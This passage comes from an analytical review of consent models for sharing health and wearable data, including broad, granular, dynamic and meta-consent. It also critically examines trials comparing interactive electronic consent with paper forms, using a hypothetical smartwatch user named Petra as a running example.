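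EU law gives some support to broad consent. A recital to the GDPR allows people to consent to "certain areas of scientific research" if the researchers follow recognised ethical standards. It does not cover companies that want consent for unspecified commercial uses.

The US Common Rule, which governs human research that federal agencies conduct or fund, explicitly allows broad consent. Since January 2019, researchers have been able to ask people once for permission to store their identifiable information or specimens and use them in later studies, even if a clinic first collected them for care. Researchers must describe the types of research well enough that a reasonable person would expect the consent to cover the later studies. They must also explain what they may use, whether they may share it and with what kinds of institution, and how long they will keep it, which may be indefinitely.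 Researchers who do not plan to tell participants about each study must warn them that they will not hear the details and might have refused some of the studies.

Few American institutions have used the provision. If someone refuses broad consent, an ethics committee cannot later waive the consent requirement for research on that person's identifiable records. A hospital that asks all its patients must therefore track everyone who refused. Researchers have easier options, such as asking the committee for a waiver without first seeking broad consent, or using de-identified data (records without names and other direct identifiers), which generally fall outside the Common Rule. The rule also would not usually apply to Petra's watch company if it trained a model with its own money.

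### Granular consent and the cost of detail

Granular consent gives people separate choices by type of data, recipient or purpose. Tiered consent is a simpler version with a few levels, such as this study only, any sleep research, or any research at all. In 1999, the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission recommended consent forms of this kind, with options ranging from no research use to any future study. With granular consent, Petra would see a list of switches, and the company would record her answer to each. Her answers would also apply to new uses in the same categories, but the company would have to add a question for any use that didn't fit one.

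Granular consent lets Petra agree to some uses of her data and refuse others, which the single button did not allow. Kassam and colleagues reviewed 75 studies, seven of which compared consent models. In five of those seven, participants preferred granular, informative and transparent choices. In one, 955 of 1,246 people withheld at least one item from a particular researcher. However, making many choices takes more effort than saying you want them, and more than half of the 75 studies concerned hypothetical views.

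The number of choices grows quickly. Suppose the consent screen lists four types of data (heart rate, sleep, cycle dates and location), three recipients (the watch company, the hospital and an advertising firm) and three purposes (research, model training and marketing). Asking about every combination separately requires 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 choices, which would take six minutes at ten seconds each. A fifth type of data would raise the number to 45 choices. A designer could drop the absurd combinations, such as the hospital using the user's location for marketing, but many would remain.

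A shorter screen could ask separately which data, recipients and purposes Petra accepts, with 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 boxes to tick. But then she could not share her cycle dates with the hospital while sharing only her heart rate with the company. If she ticked both types of data and both recipients, each recipient would get both types.

Pakianathan, Islambouli and colleagues (2026), in *Designing and Evaluating Granular Consent for Data Sharing in Cardiac Disease Prevention*, tested a similar trade-off with seven heart patients aged 55 to 74. Their single-step version put recipients and purposes on one screen. The multi-step version spread the choices over several screens, and only this version let patients match types of data to recipients. Each patient tried both prototypes on a phone, in an order that varied between patients, then filled in questionnaires and gave an interview.

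The questionnaires showed no statistically significant difference between the single-step and multi-step versions in usability, workload, perceived control or willingness to share. Patients rated both versions as highly usable, and average willingness to share was 5 out of 7 for each. Perceived control was slightly higher with the single-step version, at 5.6 against 4.9, although the multi-step version offered more control.

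Seven people are too few to show that the versions are equivalent. Even if six of the seven had rated one version as easier, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.125, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The patients had also tracked their own health for over a year and were already willing to share data, so they were probably more comfortable with such screens than most people their age. They were testing a prototype, and their answers did not affect their own records.

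At most four of the seven patients interviewed clearly preferred the multi-step version. Pakianathan and colleagues report that most patients preferred it and give the number as seven, which would be all of them, but their own quotations contradict this. One patient chose the single-step version as "simpler, clearer", another liked it for being shorter, and a third wanted something in between.

The patients' reasons are more informative than the count. Several were happy to give doctors and researchers general permission but wanted finer control over insurers and policymakers, whom they trusted less. Some also wanted the screen to disclose any use of AI at the start or list it as a separate choice. This limited evidence suggests that a consent screen should offer more detailed choices for the recipients patients trust less. Petra could set her permission for the hospital in one tap and see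 the full list of options for the advertising firm.

### Dynamic consent

Dynamic consent is a digital interface through which people learn of new uses of their data and can change their choices over time. Kaye and colleagues trace it to EnCoRe, a British project that ran from 2008 to 2012 and worked with three Oxford biobanks. If the hospital used dynamic consent, Petra would have a page showing how researchers were using her records. She could accept or refuse a new study, withdraw from an old one, read about results, or change how often the hospital contacts her.

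The system stores Petra's current choices. In the design Kaye and colleagues describe, software also cryptographically attaches those choices to her records as machine-readable rules called "sticky policies". A laboratory that receives her sleep data can then see that she has permitted only sleep research. This helps recipients who want to comply. But anyone who can read the decrypted records can also copy them without the rules, so the hospital would still need contracts and audits.

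The best argument for dynamic consent is that Petra can decide about each study once it exists, rather than in advance. She can also leave one study without leaving them all. Kaye and colleagues suggest that this may keep some people from withdrawing completely. They also expect recruitment to be cheaper, since the software can find participants who are willing to hear about a given type of study.

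Critics of dynamic consent usually object that it will cause consent fatigue, because they expect participants to face repeated requests about trivial changes as well as serious ones. Kaye and colleagues reply that dynamic consent is a tool for managing other kinds of consent and does not replace them. Someone who dislikes requests can use the interface to give broad consent and turn off updates. This is a fair reply for people who find and use the setting, but it also means that a platform can be called dynamic even if most of its users have given broad consent and never return. The system also costs money to install and run, and people without internet access need another way to use it.

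### Meta-consent

In meta-consent, people choose in advance how they want to be asked about different kinds of future use of their data. Ploug and Holm proposed it in 2015, partly as a remedy for routinisation. For each type of data and each type of research, Petra would pick one of four rules: ask me about every project, ask me only about broad categories, always allow it, or never allow it. The system would store her rules. When a researcher applied to use her records, it would either send her a request or apply the rule she had chosen. Ploug and Holm want people to be able to change their rules at any time and to receive regular reminders to review them.

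They tested the idea in Denmark in 2016 with a smartphone app, which also estimated how many requests each person's choices would produce. Of 1,000 adults they invited, 221 completed it, in a median time of about four and a half minutes. The answers depended heavily on who would do the research:

| Rule | Public research | Private commercial research |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask me | 30% | 62% |
| Ask me rarely, about broad categories | 24% | 19% |
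| Always allow | 45% | 15% |
| Never allow | 1% | 4% |

These differences are the best argument for meta-consent, because no single rule would suit most of the people who used the app. But 62% wanted a request for every commercial project, so even under meta-consent companies would have to ask most people repeatedly, which would bring back the fatigue.

More than three-quarters of the users said the choices were easy to understand, but Ploug and Holm did not test their understanding. The users were also somewhat better educated than Danes in general. Even someone who understands the rules may choose badly, because they have to guess about projects that do not exist yet. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* gives the example of a person who asks for no further contact and so misses a study they would have liked to join.

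The app was only the front end, and a working system also needs a way to send requests and match the answers to records. Ploug and Holm think this would be fairly easy in Denmark and Norway, where everyone has a personal identification number and citizens must have an official electronic mailbox. A company that sells watches in fifty countries has no comparable system of ID numbers and mailboxes.

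### The Standard Health Consent

*The Social Contract for Health and Wellness Data Sharing* (2023) introduced the Standard Health Consent, a proposed standard form of broad and dynamic consent, particularly for data from apps and wearables. Petra would use one shared platform instead of a different screen for each product. She would choose which data from her watch and her hospital may enter her personal health record, and then who may use them, for her own care or for other purposes.

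Welzel, Ostermann and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling secure and self determined health data sharing and consent management*, describe how the platform might handle a new request. They would combine the platform with a blockchain, a shared log that several organisations keep and none can alter without the others noticing. A researcher applies to the platform, which compares the application with Petra's preferences and either asks her or answers automatically. If she has allowed the use, the researcher gets a secure link to the data for an agreed period. The blockchain records the permission and each access, but the data are stored elsewhere. If Petra revokes her permission, the link stops working almost immediately, but revoking it cannot retrieve a copy the researcher has already made.

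A single place to manage every app is attractive, especially for someone who uses a smartwatch, a period tracker and two hospitals. The main weakness is that companies would have to join. Welzel and colleagues acknowledge that many makers of wearables earn money from users' data and have little reason to hand over control, so they expect adoption to depend on regulation, public pressure or public-sector platforms. They also hypothesise that people with more control will share more data, but their framework is at an early stage and they have not yet tested this.

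### Petra's four data uses under each model

The table assumes that Petra says yes to the advice and the hospital study, and no to model training and advertising.

| Model | Sleep and cycle advice | Hospital study | Training the next model | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | She agrees to this use at set-up | The hospital asks about this study, and again about the next | The company asks about this project; she refuses | The company asks; she refuses |
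| Broad | Needs a separate agreement, because broad consent is for research | One agreement covers this study and later ones that a committee approves | Goes ahead without a new request if the agreement includes commercial development | Outside a research agreement |
| Granular | She switches it on | She allows sleep and cycle data but not location | She leaves it off | She leaves it off |
| Dynamic | She agrees and can change her mind later | She gets a message about the study, accepts, and can leave it later | She gets a message when the company plans the training, and refuses | She refuses, and can check the setting later |
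| Meta-consent | Outside the model, which covers research | Her rule for public research is "always allow", so nobody asks | Her rule for commercial research is "always ask", so she gets a request and refuses | Outside the model |
| Standard Health Consent | The platform passes her permission to the app | The platform finds that her preferences allow it and releases the data | The platform finds no permission and blocks the request | The platform finds no permission and blocks the request |

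Broad consent is the only model here that could let the training go ahead against her wishes, depending on one phrase in the agreement. The last row applies only to data that companies route through the platform. If the watch sends its readings straight to the company's server, the platform cannot block them.

### What people did on working platforms

Four evaluations show how people use such systems in practice. *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022) describes a health study in a rural valley in northern Italy that has used dynamic consent since 2011. *Evaluation of CTRL* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2023) examines an Australian platform that heart patients could use after joining a genetics study. *Individuals' preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2026) reports results from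 the same research group's later adaptation of CTRL for Mackenzie's Mission, which screened couples for their chance of having a child with a severe genetic condition. *Insights From the Development of a Dynamic Consent Platform* (Xiong, Bonner and colleagues, 2024) reports on tests of ATHENA, a platform for recruiting patients in Queensland into research.

| Platform | People in the study | How many used it | How many later changed a choice |
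|---|---|---|---|
| CHRIS | 13,393 | All, because joining required it | 22 between 2011 and 2018 |
| CTRL | 600 | 91 registered; 67 of the 86 with usage data logged in only once | None |
| Mackenzie's Mission | 18,212 | 4,288 made detailed choices | 282 |
| ATHENA | 99 | 44 logged in, and 25 of them gave consent | Not reported |

ATHENA's better figures than CTRL's may partly reflect how it recruited, since its recruits came from a list of people who had already agreed to hear about research. Staff telephoned them, reached 67, and set up accounts for the 59 who were interested. Most of the CTRL patients received only an email and had to register themselves. (The abstract of the ATHENA paper gives 22 consents, but its figure of 57% fits the 25 in the main text.) Consenting was also a small step for these 25 people, since it only allowed a research team to contact them.

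Mackenzie's Mission shows how much the placement of consent questions affects whether people answer them. Most participants enrolled through a website that put detailed choices about future research on an optional page, and only about 23% of them made any. Of those who made none, 91% had never opened the page. Another 86 people, most of whom had technical trouble with the website, used a form that included the same optional questions as a step in enrolment, and 87% answered them. This second group was small and not randomly assigned, but the difference is large.

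The other three-quarters of the participants gave broad consent on a different page. Haas and colleagues caution that this was not necessarily an active preference, and the detailed answers support their caution. Of the people who made detailed choices, 78% allowed universities to use their data, but only 34% allowed commercial organisations and 31% agreed to every proposed user and type of research. These people may have been more cautious than the rest, but it would still be rash to assume that everyone who gave broad consent was content with commercial use.

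Few people changed their choices on any platform. In the Italian study, 22 people did so in seven years, or about one in 600. The rest may have been satisfied, or may have forgotten that they could make changes. The Australian results suggest that reminders matter. In Mackenzie's Mission, about 60% of the changes came within an hour of the person's first answer, so they were probably part of the same visit. Later changes clustered after the test results arrived and after an email warned that the website would soon close. But when the CTRL team emailed 50 people, as they had requested, to tell them that researchers had received their data, none of them logged back in, perhaps because they only wanted to be informed.

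None of the four evaluations shows that dynamic consent keeps people in a study. Mascalzoni and colleagues report that 77% and 86% of invitees took part in two smaller studies within CHRIS, and they credit their communication with participants for good recruitment and retention. But they had no comparison group with ordinary consent, and CHRIS might have recruited and kept participants anyway because it is local and its staff speak the valley's dialect. The CTRL researchers compared users with non-users and found no significant difference in trust, satisfaction, regret or knowledge, but they considered the sample too small for reliable conclusions.

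The evidence on consent fatigue is also weak. The CTRL researchers saw no sign of it, since over 90% of registered users completed every step and nobody asked for less contact. But 85% of the patients in the study never registered, and patients tired of consent requests would probably be among them. Most users also spent less than three minutes on the first page, which included a three-minute introductory video.

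All four platforms served research projects with public or academic backing. *Dynamic Consent for Secondary Use of Health Data* (2026) leaves open whether the approach can scale to systems as large as the European Health Data Space. There is even less evidence about commercial apps, whose users may never have spoken to anyone at the company.

### A hybrid for banks of smartphone data

The newest proposal aims to reduce how often people are asked for consent while keeping the important questions. In *Building the foundations for global data banking in digital phenotyping*, O'Dea, Naz and colleagues (2026) describe a databank they are setting up on young people with depression. Digital phenotyping means inferring someone's behaviour or health from phone and watch sensors, for example by measuring how far they travel from home. The sensors run all day, and participants may not realise how much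 the data could reveal. O'Dea and colleagues also warn of a "consent misconception", in which people do not distinguish between joining a study and letting someone process their personal data.

The model combines broad and dynamic consent. At enrolment, participants give one overall authorisation for the research in the original proposal, with tiered permissions for storing their data in the bank. Written rules set out who may apply for access, for which kinds of research and under what security. Researchers then send participants a yearly summary and report new privacy risks. They contact participants about consent again only if the project's scope or the access approvals change, and participants who object can opt out.

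New kinds of processing, such as training a new AI model, use dynamic consent, which lets participants update, pause or withdraw their permission. If Petra joined, she could contribute her sleep data to the bank and later refuse to let researchers use them to train a model that predicts depression. Models already trained on her data would not change. The researchers would record each model's training data and the consent that applied at the time.

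*Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* (2025) suggests a simpler compromise called dynamic broad consent. Patients would agree once, then use an app to follow finished and planned studies and withdraw from any they disliked. They would not have to approve each study, but they would have to keep reading the updates, and experience with CTRL suggests that many would not keep reading them.

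O'Dea and colleagues sensibly put the extra requests where the risk is likely to change, but nobody has tested their model as a whole. They argue that participants will probably accept it because biobanks already use similar methods. They also cite reviews that credit dynamic consent with better engagement and retention, but the four evaluations do not establish these benefits. The closest experiment they mention is MindKind, a randomised trial that offered young people different arrangements for consent and data governance. Enrolment did not differ between the arrangements, so the trial does not support the hope that more control leads to more sharing.

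It may also be unclear which of the two parts applies to a new AI model. The model could be a new kind of processing, which requires dynamic consent, or a routine continuation of the original research, which does not. The researchers who want to train it have an interest in how it is classified. O'Dea and colleagues would give people who have lived with mental illness votes on the committees that control access, which should help. In the EU, not responding to an opt-out notice does not count as consent under the GDPR. If the original authorisation did not cover a change, the databank would have to ask participants again or find another legal ground, such as the exception for research.

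## Do people understand more with interactive consent than with paper?

None of the consent models above ensures that people know what they have agreed to. Interactive consent, which people give on a digital device, might help by adding video, explanations on demand or a quiz with feedback. In trials, people who use it often know somewhat more than people who read a paper form, and rarely know less. The benefit is most plausible when the software asks questions and corrects wrong answers. Adding a video to a written form has made little difference in recent trials. Almost all the participants were considering medical research or treatment, so the results are weak evidence of whether Petra would understand a company's plans for her data.

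### The 2013 iPad trial

Rowbotham, Astin and colleagues (2013), in *Interactive Informed Consent*, compared consent on an iPad with consent on paper. They used the consent form from a real study of nerve damage caused by chemotherapy. That study involved three visits over six months and tested how well patients could feel heat and cold. The 90 participants were 15 research professionals, mostly members of ethics committees, and 75 patients from ordinary clinics. None of the patients had cancer, so they had to imagine having it and deciding whether to join the study.

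Software randomly assigned people to two groups. The paper group read the form. The iPad group watched a video of just under six minutes, read the same form on the screen and then took a seven-question multiple-choice quiz. After a wrong answer, the software returned them to the relevant passage before they tried again, and it moved on after three attempts. Participants were due to take a 12-question online test the next day.

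Among the 55 patients who took the test, the iPad group averaged 75% and the paper group 58%, a difference of about two questions. The gap was similar among the 14 professionals, 77% against 57%, although with so few people it could be due to chance. The professionals scored about the same as the patients, so their experience with consent forms did not seem to help.

Five of the test questions had already appeared in the quiz. The gap between the two groups of patients was 22 percentage points on those five and 13.5 points on the other seven. Rowbotham and colleagues reasonably conclude that repetition explains only part of the improvement, but 13.5 points probably overstates the gap on new questions. One of the seven asked what would happen if a participant suffered a burn and needed treatment, and the quiz had asked almost the same thing about accidental injuries. Without that question,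 the gap is about 9.5 points.

The patients' gains also varied a great deal from question to question:

| Test question | In the iPad quiz? | iPad group correct | Paper group correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long does the study last? | Yes | 96% | 59% |
| What are the risks of the heat and cold test? | Yes | 77% | 48% |
| What is the main reason for the study? | Yes | 69% | 72% |
| What happens if you are burned and need treatment? | A similar question | 96% | 59% |
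| Whom do you call if you are injured? | No | 89% | 72% |
| Whom do you call about your rights? | No | 15% | 14% |
| May you stop at any time? | No | 85% | 86% |

The iPad group was no more likely to know why the study was being done, even though the quiz had covered it. Most people in both groups knew they could stop, which left little room for improvement. Judging by the percentages, only four people in each group knew whom to call about their rights. If that question had four options, like those in the quiz, random guessing would have produced more correct answers.

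The trial cannot show which part of the iPad version helped. Its users got a video and a quiz with corrections, and they spent more time with the material (22.7 minutes on average, against 13.2 for the paper group), though slightly less on the form itself. Paper readers might have caught up if they had taken a quiz on paper or read the form twice. Rowbotham and colleagues found no correlation between time and test scores, which is evidence against time as the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a slow reader may take longer without learning more. To separate the causes, researchers would need at least four groups with similar total time: the form alone, the form with a video, the form with a quiz, and the form with both.

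Another weakness is that the analysis leaves out 21 of the 90 participants, including 20 patients, who never took the test. The percentages imply that 26 patients remained in the iPad group and 29 in the paper group, so the losses were probably fairly even. Still, the people who didn't take the test may have understood less than those who did.

The setting was also unusual, because participants knew that a test was coming, 73% of the patients had at least a college degree, and nobody explained the form to the paper group. *Comprehension by Caregivers and Adolescents of Clinical Trial Information* (2023) makes a related criticism of an earlier experiment, that people who read a paper form without staff going through it with them may do worse than they would in a real study. But few people spend 13 minutes on a form in real life. Rowbotham and colleagues cite an emergency-department study in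 which only 53% of those who agreed to take part read the two-page form, and most of those who did spent less than a minute on it. A compulsory quiz might help such people more than it helped the diligent readers in the trial, or they might abandon the quiz.

### What the 2023 review counted

*Comparative Effectiveness of eConsent* (Edwin Cohen, Byrom and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 35 studies with 13,281 participants. Twenty compared understanding between electronic and paper consent, and none found better overall understanding with paper. Of the ten that the reviewers rated as having high validity, six found significantly better understanding of at least some concepts with electronic consent, and four found no significant difference. In a separate review, Kassam and colleagues found improvements in 11 of 15 studies.

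The consistent direction of these results is good evidence that electronic consent does not generally make understanding worse, but weaker evidence that it improves understanding by a worthwhile amount. The validity rating covers only how a study measured understanding, so a small trial could get the top rating by using an established questionnaire. In *Implementation of Electronic Informed Consent in Biomedical Research and Stakeholders' Perspectives*, De Sutter, Zaçe and colleagues (2020) rated the quality of ten randomised trials. None scored above three on a five-point scale, and six scored one. The low scores are partly unavoidable, because the scale gives points for blinding and participants can tell whether they are using a tablet.

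A gain on "at least some concepts" is also an easy standard to meet, because some answers will differ by chance if researchers compare enough of them. One trial with 109 adolescents found significant differences on two of nine questions about the decision and none in the total score. Cohen and colleagues counted it among the studies with better understanding, although not among the ten strongest.

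Two of the five reviewers worked for the drug company AstraZeneca, and Byrom worked for Signant Health, which sells electronic consent software. Both companies could benefit from a verdict in favour of electronic consent. That does not make the count wrong, but the review has other limitations. The reviewers did not register a plan in advance, and their search ended in November 2021. They also acknowledge that researchers may be more likely to publish trials that find a difference.

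The label "eConsent" has been used for very different products, from a digitised paper form to a fully interactive program. One proposal is to reserve it for products that combine multimedia with interactive features, which would make future reviews easier to interpret.

### Why individual trials disagree

In 2016, Christian Simon and colleagues came closer to separating the effects of elements that Rowbotham and colleagues had combined. *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension* (Gouda, Glover and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. People considering a biobank learned about it either in person or through multimedia, and some in each group also answered 13 interactive questions. The multimedia and the questions each improved understanding independently.

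According to Cohen and colleagues, this trial had 200 participants and the electronic format had a small effect, accounting for about 2% of the variation in scores that other factors did not explain. The questions matter more for app design than the format, because a person can ask them as well as a tablet can. For instance, a surgeon may ask patients to repeat back what they have heard. Rowbotham and colleagues cite a trial of 575 surgical patients in which this raised average scores from 68.2% to 71.4%, also a small gain.

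*Communicating With Diverse Patients About Participating in a Biobank*, a larger trial by Simon, Wang and colleagues, compared electronic consent with a face-to-face process among 501 participants. Cohen and colleagues report that both groups understood about the same amount, but people who used the electronic version were less confident that they had understood. Fewer of them enrolled, although similar proportions of both groups had said straight afterwards that they intended to. Simon and colleagues advise researchers to consider keeping a face-to-face process for people whom the electronic version serves badly.

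This trial may have found no gain because a conversation is harder to improve on than a form that people read alone. Another trial, which Erin Rothwell and colleagues published in 2020, did find a gain. It had 669 participants and concerned a Michigan biobank that keeps leftover blood from newborn screening. Cohen and colleagues report that people who watched a video or used an interactive app knew more than those who had the standard process. Only the video group also rated its own understanding higher, and fewer people consented after using the app. The interactive app had no clear advantage over the video in this trial. Johnson, Ponsaran and colleagues, in an abstract for the *2023 APHL/ISNS Newborn Screening Symposium*, report that the team has since begun to introduce the tools into routine care.

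Abujarad, Peduzzi and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing a Multimedia Digital Informed Consent Tool With Traditional Paper-Based Methods*, tested a more elaborate program with 50 people deciding whether to join a real study of lung disease. The program had narration, animated videos and quizzes, and participants could revisit any section. In the paper group, a coordinator read the form aloud and answered questions. Average scores were 11.0 out of 13 with the program and 10.6 with paper. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.5 points in favour of paper to 1.3 in favour of the program, so a modest benefit remains possible.

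The paper group's high scores left little room for the program to do better. For example, everyone in both groups knew they would be paid. But neither version explained who would pay for treating an injury, and only 9 of 25 people in the program group and 12 of 25 in the paper group answered this correctly. Abujarad and colleagues conclude that interactive consent "can enhance comprehension", but their main test does not show this. The same coordinator, who knew which group each person was in, ran the consent sessions and collected the surveys.

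Interactive consent may help most when people struggle with paper, and may add little for those who read easily. Cohen and colleagues report two small trials that included both outpatients in schizophrenia research and healthy volunteers. On a ten-question test of understanding, the outpatients did significantly better with electronic consent, but the healthy volunteers did not. They also report a trial of 311 people in the Gambia, in which a multimedia tool improved scores at three of four checks, including one after 21 days. *Electronic informed consent* (2023), a review of studies within randomised trials, found large benefits from audio-visual material for people who could not read or write.

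### Trials and meta-analyses since 2022

In the largest recent trial, by Gouda and colleagues, adding video made no difference. The trial was embedded in a real study of obesity and heart disease at Duke University, which 1,535 people could join online. Everyone received an 11-page text, and three of the four groups also got a video of about 13.5 minutes featuring a physician, an actor playing a patient or an animation. Between 53% and 62% of each group agreed to take part, with no significant difference between groups.

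After consenting, 884 people took a seven-question test. In the text-only group, 87% got at least five answers right, compared with 84% to 87% in the video groups. All four groups used a screen, so the study did not test paper forms, and the videos did not ask viewers to answer anything. Gouda and colleagues suggest that shorter clips might work better. They could not test people who had declined or given up, some of whom may have left because the material confused them.

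Other recent comparisons with written forms also found little difference. *Short-Form Video Informed Consent Compared With Written Consent* (2024) covers 435 adolescents and young adults who considered a vaping study. They averaged 8.84 out of 11 after a short video and 8.62 after a written form. The video group did better on four questions and the written group on two. *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* (2025) reports median scores of 11 and 10 out of 12. The researchers calculated that the results were about four times as likely if the formats were equally good as if they differed.

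In *Acceptability and effectiveness of a study information video* (2025), young people scored an average of 25.4 with or without the video. The confidence interval excluded a difference of more than about half a point in either direction. About 15% of participants did not understand why they were signing the consent form, so a video that performs as well as the usual process can still leave basic gaps in understanding.

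The main exception is a trial at Geisinger Health, an American hospital system. *eConsent vs. Traditional Consent Among Prospective Biobank Participants*, a 2025 preprint, reports average scores of 85.8 for electronic consent and 76.5 for the usual process among 604 people. The researchers set out only to show that electronic consent was not worse, but the nine-point gap is far larger than chance would explain. Their software resembles the consent process in All of Us, the US government's health research programme, and in studies that run on Apple's ResearchKit, so this trial is the closest of these to what Petra would see if the hospital recruited her through an app.

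Geisinger Health's public registration, *Trial to Compare eConsent With Standard Consent Among Prospective Biobank Participants*, describes two consent processes. In the usual process, a trained staff member followed a script, invited questions and offered the patient a seven-page form. Patients in the other group received an iPad that explained the biobank screen by screen, let them tap to learn more and included questions to check their understanding. A staff member was present in both groups.

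Some details of the design could have favoured the iPad. Staff assigned patients by whether a stopwatch reading ended in an odd or even number, which is easier to manipulate than assignment by computer. Patients who repeatedly refused the iPad moved to the paper process, which could bias the comparison if the analysis counted them in the paper group. The iPad group also took the final test on an iPad, while the other group took it on paper. None of this clearly explains the nine-point difference, but another hospital should repeat the trial with stricter procedures.

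Two recent meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, are more favourable than most of the individual trials. *The use of e-consent in surgery and application to neurosurgery* (Mirza, Khoja and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 63 studies, including 44 randomised trials, and found that electronic tools significantly increased patients' knowledge. *Enhancing Informed Consent* (Jamal, Samnani and colleagues, 2026) pooled nine studies and found an odds ratio of 2.21 for knowledge. If 58% of people answered a question correctly with ordinary consent, that odds ratio would raise the figure to about 75%.

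However, the results of the nine studies varied widely, and Jamal and colleagues estimate that 87% of this variation was due to something other than chance. A designer therefore cannot use the average result to predict the effect of a particular consent screen. Mirza and colleagues also included studies that added an electronic tool to the usual conversation. Patients in those studies may have learned more simply because they received more explanation.

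As of late 2026, the evidence supports questions with feedback more than it supports video. The Geisinger software, which checked understanding, had the clearest recent gain, while trials that mainly replaced text with video, or added a video, found no improvement. In an older review that Rowbotham and colleagues cite, only 3 of 12 multimedia trials significantly improved understanding, but all five trials with tests or feedback did. A simple explanation is that a question can reveal a specific mistake in time to correct it, while someone who misunderstands a video may never find out.

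This conclusion is tentative, because the trials differed in many other ways and a quiz may just let participants practise the answers to the final test. Optional features seem less promising. De Sutter and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which only 20 of 491 patients clicked on any link for more information.

Putting a consent form on a phone does not make its sentences clearer, and improving the text may be cheaper than making the form interactive. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) describe existing forms as long, legalistic and written at an 11th-grade reading level, roughly that of a 16-year-old.

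### What the tests measure

A higher score can mean that someone recognises the right answer in a list, can explain it without help or sees how it applies to their own life. Someone can also feel well informed without being able to do any of these. Cohen and colleagues describe five established instruments, which mix these abilities differently:

| Instrument | What participants do |
|---|---|
| Quality of Informed Consent (QuIC) | Mark 20 statements "agree", "unsure" or "disagree", then rate their own understanding of 14 topics |
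| Digitized Informed Consent Comprehension Questionnaire (DICCQ) | Answer 26 questions, seven of them by speaking from memory |
| Brief Informed Consent Evaluation Protocol (BICEP) | Answer 12 open questions, including whether they felt pressure to take part |
| UC San Diego Brief Assessment of Capacity to Consent (UBACC) | Answer 10 open questions about matters such as purpose, risks and withdrawal |
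| MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research (MacCAT-CR) | Give answers that an assessor scores for understanding, appreciation, reasoning and ability to state a choice |

Multiple-choice tests are quick and easy to score, but they can make people seem to understand more than they do. A user might pick "the company may share your data with research partners" from four options without being able to say who the partners are. An open question would reveal this, but someone has to judge the answers, and people who express themselves well have an advantage.

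Self-ratings are even less reliable as evidence of knowledge. In Rowbotham and colleagues' trial, the iPad users scored much higher but did not rate their understanding significantly higher. In the larger trial by Simon and colleagues, people who consented electronically knew just as much but felt less sure. In *An Electronic Tool to Support Patient-Centered Broad Consent*, Golembiewski, Mainous and colleagues (2021) asked 734 patients to share their health records for research, using one of three electronic forms. Six months later, patients who had seen extra messages meant to build trust felt they understood more than patients who had seen only the interactive details. The messages may have taught them something, or merely reassured them. A company that measured only how well users felt they understood could improve its results just by reassuring them.

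Appreciation, the ability to see what the facts mean for oneself, is closer to what a person needs to make a decision, but there is less evidence that it improves. In one of the schizophrenia trials, multimedia significantly improved the outpatients' scores for understanding and for stating a choice, but not for appreciation or reasoning. In the rheumatology trial, only about 35% of participants correctly answered the one question that required an inference, with either format, compared with about 90% for the factual questions. One question is too little to generalise from, but it shows that people can score well overall without working out what the facts imply.

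Researchers often test people soon after they read the consent form, but people can use their right to withdraw only if they remember it months later. Cohen and colleagues report a trial with 56 people that used a 38-question survey after six months. Electronic consent was better on two questions and made no significant difference on the other 36.

Nobody has settled what score is good enough. Gouda and colleagues set the pass mark at five out of seven, so a person could pass while being wrong about the right to withdraw. Requiring a correct answer to every important question would turn away some people who had made a considered decision but do badly on tests. Beskow, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Improving biobank consent comprehension*, found that letting people review the material and retake a test may help, but they consider the pass mark and the consequences of failing unresolved. In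 Abujarad and colleagues' program, people could continue after a wrong answer, but a coordinator could review the results and cancel the consent. Rowbotham and colleagues would have people who made too many mistakes talk to the researchers before going further, a conversation that an app company would have to pay someone to have.

### The missing questions about data

The tests Rowbotham and Abujarad used contain 25 questions between them. Two concern personal data: what will happen to participants' health information during the study, and whether the researchers will collect their driver's licence number. None covers selling data or training a model. This omission is reasonable for studies in which the main burdens are blood samples or uncomfortable tests, but a good score doesn't show whether someone understands the choices on Petra's consent screen.

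Some evidence hints that better explanations also help people understand how their data will be used. In Abujarad and colleagues' trial, 24 of 25 people in the program group knew what would happen to their health information, compared with 19 of 25 in the paper group. The program presented that topic in an animated video instead of text. The difference is only five people on one of 13 questions, so it may be due to chance. Cohen and colleagues also report a heart study with 298 participants in which the electronic group did significantly better on a true-or-false question about data sharing. The Geisinger trial is also relevant because its biobank shares data for research and its staff explained genetic privacy.

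These are all research settings with an ethics committee. It is also easier to understand that a hospital will share coded records with other scientists than to understand what a company might do with a period tracker's data over several years. A useful trial would give users of a real app either an ordinary consent screen or an interactive one, then ask them about situations the screen had not used as examples. For example, could the company show Petra fertility advertisements because of the dates she entered? If she refused model training, could it still use last year's records? If she deleted the app, would a model that had already learned from her data change? The researchers would need to ask again some months later and include people who had refused.

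Such a test would also reveal any gaps in the company's plans, because a quiz needs correct answers. If the company has not decided which firms will receive the data or what its next model will be for, no video or feedback can teach Petra the answer.

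## Does consent work when only a phone or a chatbot is asking?

Staff took part in most of the trials above, even if they only handed over a tablet and answered questions, but an app usually has no staff present. Thousands of people can still go through a careful consent process on a phone, and a compulsory quiz can hold back those who have misunderstood, though many who start never finish. Ordinary apps require much less, and people tend to agree within a minute or so to terms they have not read.

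### Research apps with no staff

In March 2015 Apple released ResearchKit, a free toolkit for building research apps, and researchers began to recruit people they would never meet. *Consent Processes for Mobile App Mediated Research* (Moore, Tassé and colleagues, 2017) found 34 such apps in a mid-2016 search and reviewed 26 of them in full. All the studies observed people without treating them.

The apps spread their information over a series of short screens, a long consent form and a privacy policy. Most made only the screens mandatory, so people could easily miss anything that appeared only in the form or policy. The warning that researchers cannot fully guarantee privacy was in the long form for some apps and in the privacy policy for others. The screens also used softer language, with "issues to consider" in place of the long form's "risks". Eighteen of the 26 apps promised not to sell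 participants' data, and the other eight did not rule it out. None explained what would happen to the data if the databank closed.

Nine apps required people to pass a quiz. More often, the quiz corrected wrong answers and let people carry on.

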